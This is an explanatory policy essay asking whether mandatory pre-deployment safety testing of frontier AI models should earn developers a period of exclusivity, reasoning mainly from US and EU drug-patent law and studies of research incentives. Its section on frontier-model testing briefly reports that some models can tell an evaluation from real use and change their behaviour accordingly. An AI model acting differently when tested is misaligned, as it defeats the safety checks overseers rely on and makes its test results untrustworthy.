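# Should mandatory pre-deployment safety testing of AI come with compensating exclusivity?

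## The drug-law bargain and the question it raises for AI

Compensating exclusivity is a period of legal protection from competitors that a government grants a firm to make up for sales time lost to required testing and review. The best-known example is in drug law. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the trials needed for approval take years. Since 1984, the law has compensated companies for part of that time with extra protection from copies. Several proposals would now require developers of the most capable AI models to test them before release, which raises the question of whether those developers should also be compensated for the delay.

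### From patent to generic

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States it normally lasts 20 years from the date of the application, and the invention must be useful, new and not obvious to a skilled person. A patent does not give its owner permission to sell the invention. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016) explains that separate agencies grant patents and marketing approvals, using separate criteria. A patented drug may therefore never be approved for sale, and an approved drug may have no patent because the scientific literature had already described the substance.

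Inventors have good reason to file for a patent early, because it goes to the first applicant and publication or public use of an invention can destroy its claim to be new. According to the law professor Erika Lietzan's *The History and Political Economy of the Hatch–Waxman Amendments* (2018), drug firms therefore tend to file on the active ingredient, the molecule that produces the effect, before any human trial begins. The firm then runs laboratory and animal studies, which the FDA reviews before it allows testing in people. Small trials, often in healthy volunteers, show how the body processes the drug and whether it is safe. Larger trials, usually in patients, look for an effect and a suitable dose. The final trials test whether the exact product the company means to sell achieves a particular result in a particular group of patients.

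The firm then sends everything to the FDA, which aims to finish its review within ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one, while the trials usually take several years. Lietzan puts the average path from discovery to approval at ten to twelve years. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat 2025) cites recent estimates that put the cost at more than $1.5 billion per approved drug, including the cost of the many candidates that fail.

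The patent term runs during testing and review. If they take ten years from the filing date, ten of the twenty years remain at approval. Lawyers call this remainder the effective patent life. The firm has little control over its length, because the disease and the type of drug largely determine how long the trials must be. Drugs for the central nervous system, for example, consistently take longer.

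Once protection ends, generics, which are copies of approved drugs, can enter the market. The maker of a generic does not repeat the trials but shows that the copy has the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. Generics typically take most of the market very quickly. Hemphill and Sampat report an industry estimate that generics saved American purchasers $445 billion in 2023.

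Exclusivity is any legal period in which competitors may not sell a copy of a product or, in stronger forms, any competing version of it. A patent is one source of exclusivity. Drug regulators administer other forms that do not depend on a patent. Under data exclusivity, a competitor may not rely on the first firm's test data to gain approval, but it may run its own trials. Market exclusivity keeps a competing product out even if its maker has repeated all the testing.

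### The laws of 1962 and 1984

From 1938, American firms had to submit new drugs to the FDA, but they only had to show that the drugs were safe, and they could start selling if the agency did not act within 60 days. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry, mainly about prices and misleading advertising. The thalidomide disaster followed. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or malformed limbs. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug because the safety data were too thin, although the manufacturer had already distributed it to 1,200 physicians, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. They required firms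 to get the agency's explicit approval before selling a drug and to prove through well-controlled clinical studies that it worked.

Congress offered nothing in exchange for the new burden. One of Kefauver's proposals would have cut protection by making firms license every patented drug to competitors after three years, for a royalty of at most 8 percent of sales.

The burden soon reduced the effective patent life of new drugs, which averaged 13.9 years in the late 1960s and 9.5 years by 1979. Patents then ran for 17 years from the date of issue. Lietzan cites a study that attributed half of the decline to the time between the first clinical trial and approval, and a quarter to longer work before the trials. The remaining quarter came from a change outside drug regulation, as the Patent Office had begun to issue patents faster and the 17-year term therefore started sooner.

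The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1974 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had also fallen, from an average of 43 in the decade before the 1962 law to 16 after it. Critics replied that the decline had begun in the late 1950s and that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. A later comparison with Britain found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold there and sixfold in the United States over the 1960s. Regulation seems to explain a good part of the American decline, but Britain, which didn't have the 1962 law, also had a steep decline.

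Generic manufacturers had a grievance too. To copy a drug approved after 1962, they had to file a full application, as if nobody had tested the drug before. Reportedly, more than 100 such drugs had no generic competitor even though their patents had expired. In 1984 a federal appeals court made matters worse for generic manufacturers by holding in *Roche v. Bolar* that a firm infringes a patent merely by testing its copy while the patent is in force. They therefore had to wait until the patent expired to begin testing, and the originator kept the market to itself in the meantime. Regulation was thus using up part of the patent term before a new drug could be sold, while also delaying competition after the patent expired.

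Patent owners first sought a law that would only restore patent time lost before approval. The Senate passed one in 1981, but the following year it fell five votes short of the supermajority it needed in the House. By then the generic firms had organised, and in 1984 Congress addressed both groups' demands in a single statute, the Hatch-Waxman Act, named after Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Waxman. The Act lets originators extend one patent per drug to recover part of the time lost to trials and review, within fixed limits. It also gives them a form of data exclusivity, which lasts five years from approval for a wholly new active ingredient. Generic makers can file a shorter application that relies on the originator's trials, and can prepare their copies while the patent is still in force.

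Most writers describe this as a compromise from which each industry gained something, but Lietzan argues that the 1984 Act left originators worse off. Much depends on what they had before the Act, when an originator whose patent had expired often faced no copies at all. Losing that time without copies could outweigh a few years of extension. Her claim concerns the position in September 1984 and does not settle who gains from the system today. It does show that the extension was part of an exchange, since Congress granted it in the same law that made copying far easier once protection ended.

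### Frontier models and the tests they face

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions, plan a project or operate a computer, whereas older systems did one job. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 were examples in mid-2026.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating such a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before users get it. Testers set it problems in biology and chemistry to see whether it would be of real help to someone building a weapon. They place it in a simulated computer network to see whether it can break in. Specialists try to get past its safeguards with prompts, and others examine its conduct, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. These tests don't resemble a clinical trial with a fixed endpoint, and their results can mislead.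 Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

As of August 2026, AI developers in the United States submitted to federal testing voluntarily. That month, in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) called for a compulsory system that could block a release. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already urged policymakers to consider requiring government approval for frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Anthropic, itself a developer, has proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation safety.

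### What compensation would be for

If a law forbids the release of a frontier model until it has passed certain tests, should the developer then receive a period in which competitors may not sell a copy of the model, or perhaps any close rival to it? No bill or detailed proposal for such a right appears to exist as of December 2026, so the case for one has to rest on an analogy with drugs. The closest proposal is Dean Ball's (2025), under which developers who opt in to certification by private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, but their competitors would face no new restrictions.

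Whether exclusivity would be a good idea depends on its purpose, and people in the drug debate wanted it for different reasons. One was fairness, because the state had granted inventors a term of protection and then, for a public purpose, prevented some of them from using it. Supporters had precedents. After the First World War, Congress extended the patents of men who had served by three times the length of their service, and an inventor whose patent the government holds back for national security still gets the full term once the secrecy order lifts. A Senate committee complained in 1981 that a better mousetrap enjoyed 17 years of protection and a lifesaving drug fewer than ten. Public-interest members of a federal advisory panel responded by asking whether the term should also shrink when an owner fails to bring an invention to market. They also suspected that regulated firms caused some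 of the delay themselves by flooding agencies with paperwork. The fairness argument depends on how much time the rule took and who was at fault for the delay, and its supporters need not show that anyone would invent more.

Another argument for compensation is that it encourages investment. A Merck executive told a House subcommittee in 1981 that the company had dropped research on cystic fibrosis, emphysema and myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, because too little patent life would have remained. The testimony is weak evidence because Merck wanted longer patents, but the logic is clear enough. On this view, compensation succeeds only if firms take on projects they would otherwise have skipped.

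Compensation might also lead firms to run more tests, or more searching ones, than they otherwise would. The patent extension of 1984 did not serve this purpose, because proof of efficacy had already been compulsory for 22 years. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, trace the vast global system of drug experiments to the fact that a molecule earns no money until a regulator authorises it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, likewise credits the FDA's mandate with making firms invest in research and documentation.

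Evidence for one of these aims is not evidence for another. The fall in effective patent life to 9.5 years supports a complaint of unfairness, but it does not show whether longer patents would yield more drugs. Even if they did, that would not show that each drug had gone through better trials. The distinction matters even more for AI, because safety is the main reason to require the tests. A protected period could sustain investment in new models without making the testing any more thorough.

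The best argument for compensating AI developers is that competitors can copy a model without bearing the full cost of developing and testing it. A developer that must test pays for the work and loses sales while it waits. Once the model is out, a competitor can train another model on its outputs to reproduce its abilities, a technique called distillation, and may reach the market at much lower cost. If the rules make it much more expensive to go first than to follow, fewer firms will want to go first. A period of protection matched to the delay would narrow that gap without public spending, and only models that had passed would receive it. Protection might also let the regulator be more thorough, because it would worry less about discouraging development. The FDA supported patent restoration in the early 1980s partly out of concern that its own careful review was reducing the incentive to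 develop drugs. Congress could also ask for something in return, as it did in 1984, such as test methods and results that later developers may use.

The case against exclusivity starts from the years between 1962 and 1984, when drug firms ran the required trials without any patent extension. A rule that blocks sales of untested products already gives firms a strong reason to test, and anything they receive beyond what was needed to bring the testing about is rent, at the expense of customers and competitors. Little of the money would go to the research it is meant to support. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Patent-Term Extension and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1981), a study for Congress, found some increase in research reasonably likely, but its chapter *The Implications of Patent-Term Extension for Pharmaceuticals* estimated that on past form firms would put only 8 or 9 percent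 of the extra revenue into research and development. Approval rules also favour large companies even without exclusivity. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this point in opposing pre-approval, but the AI Now Institute (2024), in a second paper that finds much to learn from the FDA, also concedes that the agency's hurdles hinder competition. A protected period would add another barrier, and in its stronger form it could keep a safer rival model off the market. The analogy with drugs is weakest on existing legal rights. A drug extension prolongs a patent that the inventor already holds, whereas an AI developer may hold no comparable right over its model, so the law would have to create a monopoly before it could offer one as compensation.

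## How drug law calculates the time it gives back

The patent extension that Congress created in 1984 (35 U.S.C. § 156) returns only part of the time a drug spends in testing and review. The calculation starts with the time spent in testing and review after the patent issued, makes some deductions, and then applies two ceilings. More than half of all extensions reach one of these ceilings, so the ceiling often determines how much time a drug gets back.

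### From trial dates to an extension

For a human drug, the law defines two phases before approval. The testing phase starts when the firm's permission to test the drug in people takes effect and ends when the firm applies for approval. The approval phase then lasts until the FDA approves the drug. Laboratory and animal work before the first human trial falls in neither phase, so the firm gets no time back for it.

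Only time after the patent issues counts toward the extension. That made sense in 1984, when the patent term began at issue and earlier delays took nothing from it. Since 1995 the term has run from the filing date, so a firm can now lose patent time to trials held before issue and recover none of it.

The law then subtracts any time in which the firm did not pursue approval with due diligence, meaning the "attention, continuous directed effort, and timeliness" that one can reasonably expect of an applicant. It halves what is left of the testing phase and counts the approval phase in full. The extension can't exceed five years, and it can't carry the patent more than 14 years past the drug's approval. In symbols:

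extension = the smallest of ½T + R, 5, and 14 − L

Here T is the testing time and R is the review time, both in years, counted from after the patent issued and excluding idle periods. L is the number of years left on the original patent on the day of approval. If L is 14 or more, the firm gets no extension.

A day of review counts twice as much toward the restored time as a day of testing, so a firm might be tempted to file an incomplete application early. The FDA's regulations, in the eCFR's *Patent Term Restoration*, remove that incentive by starting the approval phase only once the application contains enough information for the agency to begin its review.

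To get the extension, the patent owner must apply to the Patent Office within 60 days of approval and choose one patent to extend. The FDA checks the dates and publishes the length of each phase, and the Patent Office calculates the extension. For Voquezna Triple Pak, a treatment for a stomach infection, the FDA counted 727 days of testing and 244 days of review (Federal Register, 2024). The formula credits half of the testing and all of the review, so it could yield at most about 20 months, even if the patent had issued before the trials began.

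The patent is also narrower during the extra years, when it covers only uses of the drug that regulators have approved. Generally, only the first approved product with a given active ingredient qualifies for an extension, so a firm can't get another one for each new version.

The diligence rule, which is meant to guard against firms letting trials drag on, depends on outsiders to enforce it. Anyone may petition the FDA within 180 days after it publishes its finding. According to the FDA's *Small Business Assistance*, an undated set of answers for applicants, nobody had ever done so. A petitioner has to supply facts, preferably with dates, about delays in another company's development programme, and few outsiders are likely to have them. The FDA may also reject a petition without considering its merits if the alleged delay is too short to change the extension, and because of the ceilings,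 even quite a long delay can be too short.

### A slow drug and a fast one

Suppose two firms each file for a patent in year 0, begin human trials in year 2 and receive the patent in year 3. Both patents would normally expire in year 20.

The slow drug needs long trials, so its maker applies for approval in year 12 and gets it in year 13. The law credits half of the nine years of testing after the patent issued, or 4.5 years, plus the full year of review. That adds up to 5.5 years, but the extension is capped at five. The patent now expires in year 25, leaving 12 years of protection after approval.

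The fast drug reaches the FDA in year 7, and the FDA approves it in year 8. Its four countable years of testing would extend the patent by two years, and the year of review would add a third. But the patent still has 12 years left at approval, so the 14-year ceiling limits the extension to two years, and the patent expires in year 22.

The ceilings also mean that a company can waste testing time without losing any of the time it gets back. The maker of the slow drug could have wasted a full year of its trials and still received five years, and the maker of the fast drug could have wasted two of its four countable years of testing and still received two.

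The table varies the length of the trials and keeps the other dates the same. Each review takes one year.

| Year of application | Year of approval | Patent years left at approval | Extension before ceilings | Extension granted | Protection after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 12 | 13 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 12 |
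| 15 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

### What one more year of trials costs

A firm considering another year of trials compares the year of sales it would soon lose with the time the extension would add at the end. On this timeline, a firm that applies for approval between years 5 and 9 gets the whole year back, because the 14-year ceiling sets the expiry date and a later approval moves that date by the same amount. Only between years 9 and 11 does the firm get back half of the added trial time, as people often summarise the law. After year 11, it gets nothing back for further testing because the extension has already reached five years.

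Even a full year returned is worth much less than the year lost, because it comes so late. If the fast drug spends one more year in trials, its maker loses the profit from year 8 to year 9 and gains the profit from year 22 to year 23, 14 years later. If the drug earns the same profit in every protected year and the firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the returned year is worth about 26 cents for each dollar of profit lost. On the same assumptions, a firm that would have applied in year 9 gets back half a year, worth about 13 cents per dollar lost, and the maker of the slow drug gets nothing.

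The extra year reduces the value of all protected sales by about 9 percent for the fast drug, 11 percent for the drug that would have reached the FDA in year 9, and 13 percent for the slow one. The 9 percent figure doesn't depend on the assumption of steady profits, because all the fast drug's income arrives a year later. The loss on the slow drug would be larger if sales grew over time, because its maker would lose a year of sales near their peak. To fully compensate the fast drug's maker, the law would have to add nearly four and a half years of protection at the end for each year of delay.

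The extension therefore never fully makes up for the time lost to a longer trial, and on this timeline it helps least with the drugs that take longest. A firm may still have good reasons to test for longer, such as a better chance of approval or stronger evidence to show doctors, but those reasons don't depend on the extension. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the trial, which makes an extra year of testing even less attractive.

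### How much firms recover in practice

Hemphill and Sampat measured how these rules have worked since 1984. They studied 826 drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2020, all with at least one patent in the Orange Book, the agency's public list of drug patents. They left out biologics, which are made in living cells and approved under a different law.

Firms obtained extensions for 571 of these drugs, or 69 percent, and the average extension was 1,076 days, just under three years. The five-year ceiling limited 83 of the extensions, and a two-year ceiling that Congress had set for drugs already in trials when the Act passed limited another 86. Together these make up 30 percent of the extensions. The 14-year ceiling limited a further 26 percent. The remaining extensions, about 44 percent, received the full amount under the formula, which counts only half of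 the trial time.

The real share may be lower. Hemphill and Sampat had to infer when the 14-year ceiling applied from whether protection ended within about a week of 14 years after approval. They checked their results against an older Patent Office list that includes some corrections missing from the current one. For the 362 drugs on both lists, 70 percent of extensions were at a ceiling according to the older list and 65 percent according to the newer one.

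A missing extension does not always mean that a drug's lost patent time went uncompensated. In their online appendix, Hemphill and Sampat found no sign of an application for 22 percent of drugs. Many of those may have had a patent with more than 14 years left at approval, which would have made an application pointless. For another 12 percent, the owner had applied but no extension was listed, because the application had failed, the firm had dropped it or the patent office had not yet decided.

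The evidence on long trials is clearer. Among drugs that had an extended patent and later faced a generic, those with longer trials had much less patent life left at approval. The extension reduced that gap but did not close it. Lietzan and the economist Kristina Acri had already found the same pattern. They had collected every restored drug patent from the Act's passage to April 2017, covering 642 drugs, according to the University of Akron's *Professors Erika Lietzan and Kristina Acri on “Distorted Drug Patents”*. Firms often hold other patents on the same drug that expire later, which would remove the disadvantage of long trials if they held up. But generic makers frequently defeat them, and Hemphill and Sampat found that drugs with longer trials still had less time on the market before the first generic.

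An owner can extend only one of a drug's patents, and firms' choices suggest which patents they trust. Patents on the active ingredient received 73 percent of the extensions, although they made up just 28 percent of the patents on the drugs concerned. A patent on something like a tablet coating may expire later, but patents on the active ingredient are much harder to overturn in court.

Other critics think the law already gives too much. Lin (2021) argues that drug monopolies have grown to nearly double the standard 20 years, calls the extension a significant driver of that growth and proposes tighter limits. But the formula adds at most five years to one patent and cannot extend it beyond 14 years after approval, so most of any further growth has to come from additional patents. The findings on long trials don't refute Lin's complaint about the total length of protection, because protection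 could be too long overall and still be distributed in a way that penalises drugs with long trials.

Hemphill and Sampat take no position on whether the total is too long or too short, but they want to remove the penalty. They suggest, among other things, letting a firm list only one patent per drug and restoring all the time that patent lost in trials. Originators would get full compensation for long trials, and generic makers would no longer have to fight multiple patents on each drug.

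### Protection that starts at approval

Besides the extension, the 1984 Act gave wholly new active ingredients, which the law calls new chemical entities, five years of data exclusivity from approval. During that time the FDA may not even accept an application that relies on the originator's data, or for the first four years if the generic maker challenges a patent. The FDA must then review the application, so a copy usually arrives some time after the period ends.

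Of the 826 drugs in Hemphill and Sampat's sample, 802 had this protection, but for most of them it is only a minimum. On the timeline above, the extended patent would outlast the five years unless approval came after year 20. The minimum matters when a drug has no patent, perhaps because its molecule was already well known, or when a court invalidates the patent.

Three-year exclusivity covers changes to approved drugs, such as a new use or form. The firm must have run or paid for new clinical studies that were essential to the approval. Akin's *FDA Seeks to Clarify 3-Year Exclusivity with New Guidance* explains that the FDA may not approve competing applications for the protected change during this time. Copies of the older version can remain on sale. Koblitz, Karst and Wicks (2026), in *FDA Guidance Sheds (Some) New Light on 3-Year New Clinical Investigation Exclusivity*, rank it below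 the longer periods but credit it with encouraging follow-on products and new uses. It is more closely tied to testing than the five-year period, because the firm gets nothing without a new study. However, a longer or more careful study earns no more exclusivity than a short one that was enough for approval.

Since 2010, biologics have had a much longer exclusivity period. A biosimilar is a close copy of a biologic that relies on the original's approval. The FDA may not accept an application for one until four years after it first licenses the original, and may not approve one until 12 years after. A biologic can also qualify for the patent extension, in which case the two protections run at the same time.

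Unlike an extended patent, the five-, three- and 12-year periods of data exclusivity do not stop a competitor that runs its own trials. Those trials are too expensive to be worthwhile for most drugs, so data exclusivity can work much like a patent.

A drug that took 12 years to develop gets the same five years of exclusivity as one that took four, and neither firm has to account for how it spent the time. Strictly speaking, such a fixed period does not compensate for delay. But extra testing only postpones this protection, whereas it leaves less of a patent's term. For a drug that relies on such a period alone, another year of trials reduces the value of its protected sales by about 9 percent at a 10 percent discount rate, however long the period is.

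*The Patent Option* (Gervais, 2019) argues for putting more weight on data exclusivity. The patent system grants the same term to a breakthrough and to a minor variation, since firms file before anyone knows whether the drug works. Gervais proposes longer data exclusivity for firms that forgo a patent and publish their clinical data, which they can often keep confidential under existing rules.

### The European certificate

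The European Union compensates for lost patent time with a supplementary protection certificate, a separate right that begins when the patent expires. Under the regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2009), it lasts for the time between the patent filing and the first marketing authorisation in the Union, minus five years, up to a maximum of five years. The calculation has no separate phases and no test of diligence, so time spent on laboratory and animal work after the filing date counts as fully as time spent on a clinical trial.

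European law returns a full year for each year of delay between years 5 and 10 after filing, and nothing for later delay. The fast drug, approved in year 8, would get a three-year certificate and 15 years of protection, one more than in the United States. The slow drug would qualify for eight years, cut to five, and end up with the same 12 years as under American law. European law is somewhat more generous to drugs of middling speed, but it also leaves the slowest drugs with less protection than faster ones.

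Europe also has its own protection that starts when a drug is approved, and it has just revised the rules. The agreed terms are eight years of data protection followed by one year of market protection (Council of the EU, 2025). Additional periods can bring the total to 11 years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The European Parliament gave its final approval in November 2026, and the law enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

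## Whether longer protection leads to more research and testing

Drug law in the United States and Europe is based on the idea that firms do more research when they expect more years without competitors. Economists assumed this for decades with little direct evidence. Two studies of the drug industry now provide some evidence, and they suggest that protection affects both how much research firms do and which projects they choose. It is much less clear whether protection also makes firms test more carefully.

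### When a firm goes ahead

Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Markets for Innovation*, set out the firm's decision as a simple model. A firm has an invention and must decide whether to develop it for sale. It goes ahead if

T × π ≥ c

where c is the cost of development, π is the yearly profit while the firm is the only seller, and T is the time it can expect to spend in that position. Under a patent,

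T = p × e × f × (discounted years from launch to patent expiry)

Here p is the chance that development succeeds. Eligibility, e, is the chance that the law offers any protection for this kind of invention. Enforceability, f, is the chance that the firm can find imitators and stop them. Only years of protection after launch count, so a longer commercialization lag, the time between invention and first sale, leaves fewer of them. Later years are also worth less, partly because firms discount future profit and partly because of obsolescence, the risk that something better replaces the product.

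If a firm relies on secrecy instead, the chance of keeping the invention secret once it is on sale replaces e and f. Secrecy has no fixed end date, but each year brings a further risk that the secret gets out. T is the larger of the two figures.

Suppose a drug is certain to succeed, its patent is fully enforceable and runs for 20 years from invention, and discounting and obsolescence reduce the value of each successive year by 10 percent. The drug costs $500 million to develop and earns $200 million a year before that reduction. If it reaches the market in year 8, T, the discounted length of protection, is about 3.1 years. The protected sales are then worth $618 million at the time of invention, so the firm goes ahead. If the drug takes until year 13, T falls to 1.3 and the sales are worth only $265 million. Five more years of patent would raise that to $365 million, which is still too little.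 The patent would have to last until year 52 to cover the development cost, because each added year is worth 10 percent less than the one before.

In other cases no length of protection is enough. Budish and colleagues call a market missing when T is zero under both secrecy and a patent. If T is zero because the trials outlast the patent, a longer patent, or one that starts at launch, solves the problem. But if the law offers no right, or nobody can enforce it, then e or f is zero and T stays at zero however long the patent lasts. For example, someone who proved that a particular combination of ordinary food supplements lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease could probably patent the regimen, but would have no way to find out who was following it.

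Longer patents also achieve little where secrecy already works. The maker of Zojirushi rice cookers has kept the logic that controls cooking time and temperature secret since the 1980s, and a few more years of patent protection would hardly have changed its plans. If a product would have covered its cost anyway, the profit from the extra time is rent. The benefit of longer protection therefore depends on how many worthwhile projects fall just short of paying for themselves, and the model can't be used to determine that number.

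### Cancer trials and the time they take

A firm that drops a project because it would take too long leaves no record of how long it would have taken. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, avoided this problem by studying cancer. A cancer trial usually has to show that a treatment helps patients live longer, so it takes more time when the patients have longer to live. The survival rate of a group of patients therefore gives a fair idea of how long a trial for them would last, even if no firm has run one.

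Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much trial length can vary. A company paid for a trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread. That trial followed the typical patient for about 13 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for a trial of a treatment for cancer that was still confined to the prostate. That trial followed the typical patient for nine years and took 18 years in all.

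Budish and colleagues matched a government registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Metastatic cancers, which have spread to distant organs, had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent and nearly 12,000 trials. Localized cancers had a survival rate of about 70 percent and about 6,000 trials. They counted fewer than 500 trials aimed at preventing cancer and more than 17,000 that enrolled patients whose cancer had returned. Overall, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

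This alone proves little, since early cancers may be harder to treat, or patients may want new treatments for them less urgently. To check, the study looked at leukemias and lymphomas, for which regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for survival and show a result sooner. Regulators can approve a leukemia drug because it brings patients' blood counts back to normal, without waiting to see how long the patients live. If scientific difficulty or weak demand explained the shortage of trials for patients with good survival prospects, the same shortage should appear in these blood cancers.

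Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with similar survival rates, and the number did not fall as survival rose. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short in any case, blood cancers and other cancers had about the same number of trials, which counts against the possibility that blood cancers are just easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting a year from the time it takes to bring a drug to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

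This is good evidence that firms respond to delay, but the comparison varied the length of trials, not patent terms. A government that cared only about patients would also prefer projects that finish sooner, so this response alone does not show that anything has gone wrong. The study therefore compared public with private funding. When the survival rate was ten points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop in privately funded trials was larger by roughly another 4.4 percent. Of about 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded, setting aside six apparent date errors. However, the registry names a sponsor for only about half of its trials. Public agencies may also deliberately fund what companies leave out, in which case firms are still neglecting long projects, but the difference between the public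 and private declines does not measure by how much.

Prevention drugs fit the same pattern. American regulators had approved six, each on the basis of either a surrogate endpoint or publicly financed trials. Makers of the cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer, which takes far less time than waiting for tumours.

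The study's best-known estimate is that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long lags. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, and the gap was widest where surrogate endpoints would have saved the most time. Budish and colleagues calculated how much longer other patients would have lived if survival had improved as much for their cancers as for blood cancers, which came to about one year each on average. Their margin of error for the total runs from 70,000 to 1.7 million years. The estimate also doesn't isolate the harm done by the patent system, because patients would gain from faster trials even if firms chose their projects perfectly.

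### Short patents or impatient firms

Another limitation of the cancer study is important for compensating exclusivity. Firms might avoid long projects because the patent runs down during the trials, or because of corporate short-termism, a tendency of managers to care too much about near-term results. Both would produce the same shortage of long trials, and Budish and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which matters more.

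The earlier example shows that a limited patent term and a firm's impatience can have nearly the same effect. Moving the launch from year 8 to year 13 reduces the drug's value to society by 41 percent, if society discounts each successive year by 10 percent and keeps benefiting after the patent ends. For a firm with the same discount rate but a 20-year patent, the delay reduces the value of protected sales by 57 percent. A firm whose patent never expires but which discounts each successive year by 15 percent loses 56 percent. Someone who could see only which projects the two firms dropped would have trouble telling them apart, but a longer patent would help only the first.

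Real firms may well have both problems. Extra protection then still has some effect, but a patent extension adds sales two decades away, which an impatient firm values very little. For the same reason, Budish and colleagues call their analysis of patent reform suggestive rather than conclusive.

With that reservation, their model supports the principle of compensation and would take it further than current law does. Under some strong assumptions, the best policy gives a product more years of protection after launch the longer it took to develop, whereas a fixed patent term gives it fewer. This is because firms consider a project with a long lag only if it is unusually valuable, and because the public pays the monopoly price only in the distant future. The assumptions include that profit is the same share of social value for every invention, and that an extra year of protection leads to the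 same number of new projects whatever the lag. They consider the 1984 extension a step in the right direction, and suggest that exclusivity starting at approval would be simpler to run than a reformed patent system.

### New uses for old drugs

The newer study comes closer to testing protection itself. The diabetes drug metformin is an example of the problem the study examines. The FDA approved metformin in 1995, and generics arrived in 2002. Cancer specialists later gathered signs that the drug might also treat or prevent tumours, but no company would pay for the large trial needed to find out. One oncologist recalled that companies lost interest when they realised the results would come only after their patent had expired.

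A company could probably have patented the use of metformin against cancer, and the FDA would have kept generic makers from marketing their copies for that purpose. But any doctor who read the results could have prescribed the cheap diabetes pill. The company would not have known which prescriptions were for cancer, and in most cases it could clearly have sued only the patients. In the model's terms, e was one and f was zero. Many small or observational studies have appeared since, and a large 2024 review found, with limited confidence, that metformin may be linked to a lower risk of many cancers. The drug may not work against cancer at all, but no firm had a commercial reason to find out.

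Before generics arrive, by contrast, the original maker is the only seller and profits from every use of its drug, old or new. Enforceability thus falls from one to zero when the first generic enters, while the molecule and the science stay the same. Budish and colleagues used this drop to study how research responds. They followed 990 non-biologic drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014 and recorded each time the agency approved one of them for a new use. They treated exclusivity as ending when the FDA approved the first generic or when the last patent or relevant exclusivity expired, whichever came first.

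Ten years before exclusivity ended, about 7 percent of drugs gained a new use in a given year. The share then fell steadily and was close to zero after exclusivity ended. Only 23 of the 511 new uses came afterwards. Publicly funded papers on these drugs continued at about ten per drug per year, so scientists had not lost interest, but privately funded papers became scarcer.

Approvals for new uses of a drug might have disappeared when exclusivity ended because firms had run out of ideas, or because they had planned ahead and brought every promising use to market in time. One of two reasons Budish and colleagues give to doubt this is that approvals for pills combining the original drug with another more than doubled that year. A generic of the single drug is not a full substitute for the combination, so a firm can still protect the combination. The increase suggests that firms still had ideas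 for these drugs and moved to products they could protect, although some of these moves may be what critics call product hopping, a way of keeping customers from switching to generics.

The other reason comes from comparing drugs that had different amounts of protected time, depending on how long their first trials took. Counting only the earliest protection, a tenth of the drugs had five years or less and another tenth had 15 or more. If the length of the first trials is unrelated to how many other diseases a drug might treat, the comparison shows the effect of additional exclusivity.

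Drugs with more exclusivity gained more new uses, but the effect was modest. One extra year was associated with about 0.02 additional uses per drug, an increase of just under 4 percent on the average of 0.52. The elasticity was between 0.35 and 0.49, meaning that doubling the protected period would raise the number of new uses by 35 to 49 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the drugs never gained a new use. Longer protection made a drug more likely to gain at least one, but among those that did, its effect on the number of new uses was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

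Budish and colleagues describe this as the first direct evidence that longer protection causes more research. The causal reading depends on the assumption about trial length, which may not hold. A drug for a slow disease may be most promising against other slow diseases, which would also take long trials. Such a drug would have few new uses even if its maker ignored the patent, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of exclusivity. The sudden stop at the end of exclusivity doesn't have this weakness, since it occurs within the life of each drug, but it is better evidence of what happens when protection ends than of what adding a year would do.

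From the same figure of 0.02, the study estimates how many uses are missing. If firms could enforce their rights over new uses for five more years, there would be 0.1 more uses per drug, or 0.4 more with 20 more years. Across the roughly 2,000 drugs approved since 1962, that is 200 to 800 uses. Budish and colleagues value each at half a billion dollars a year, for a total of $2.5 to $10 trillion in today's money. The range in the number of uses comes entirely from the choice of five or 20 years, and the upper figure assumes the effect stays constant far beyond the protection most drugs have had.

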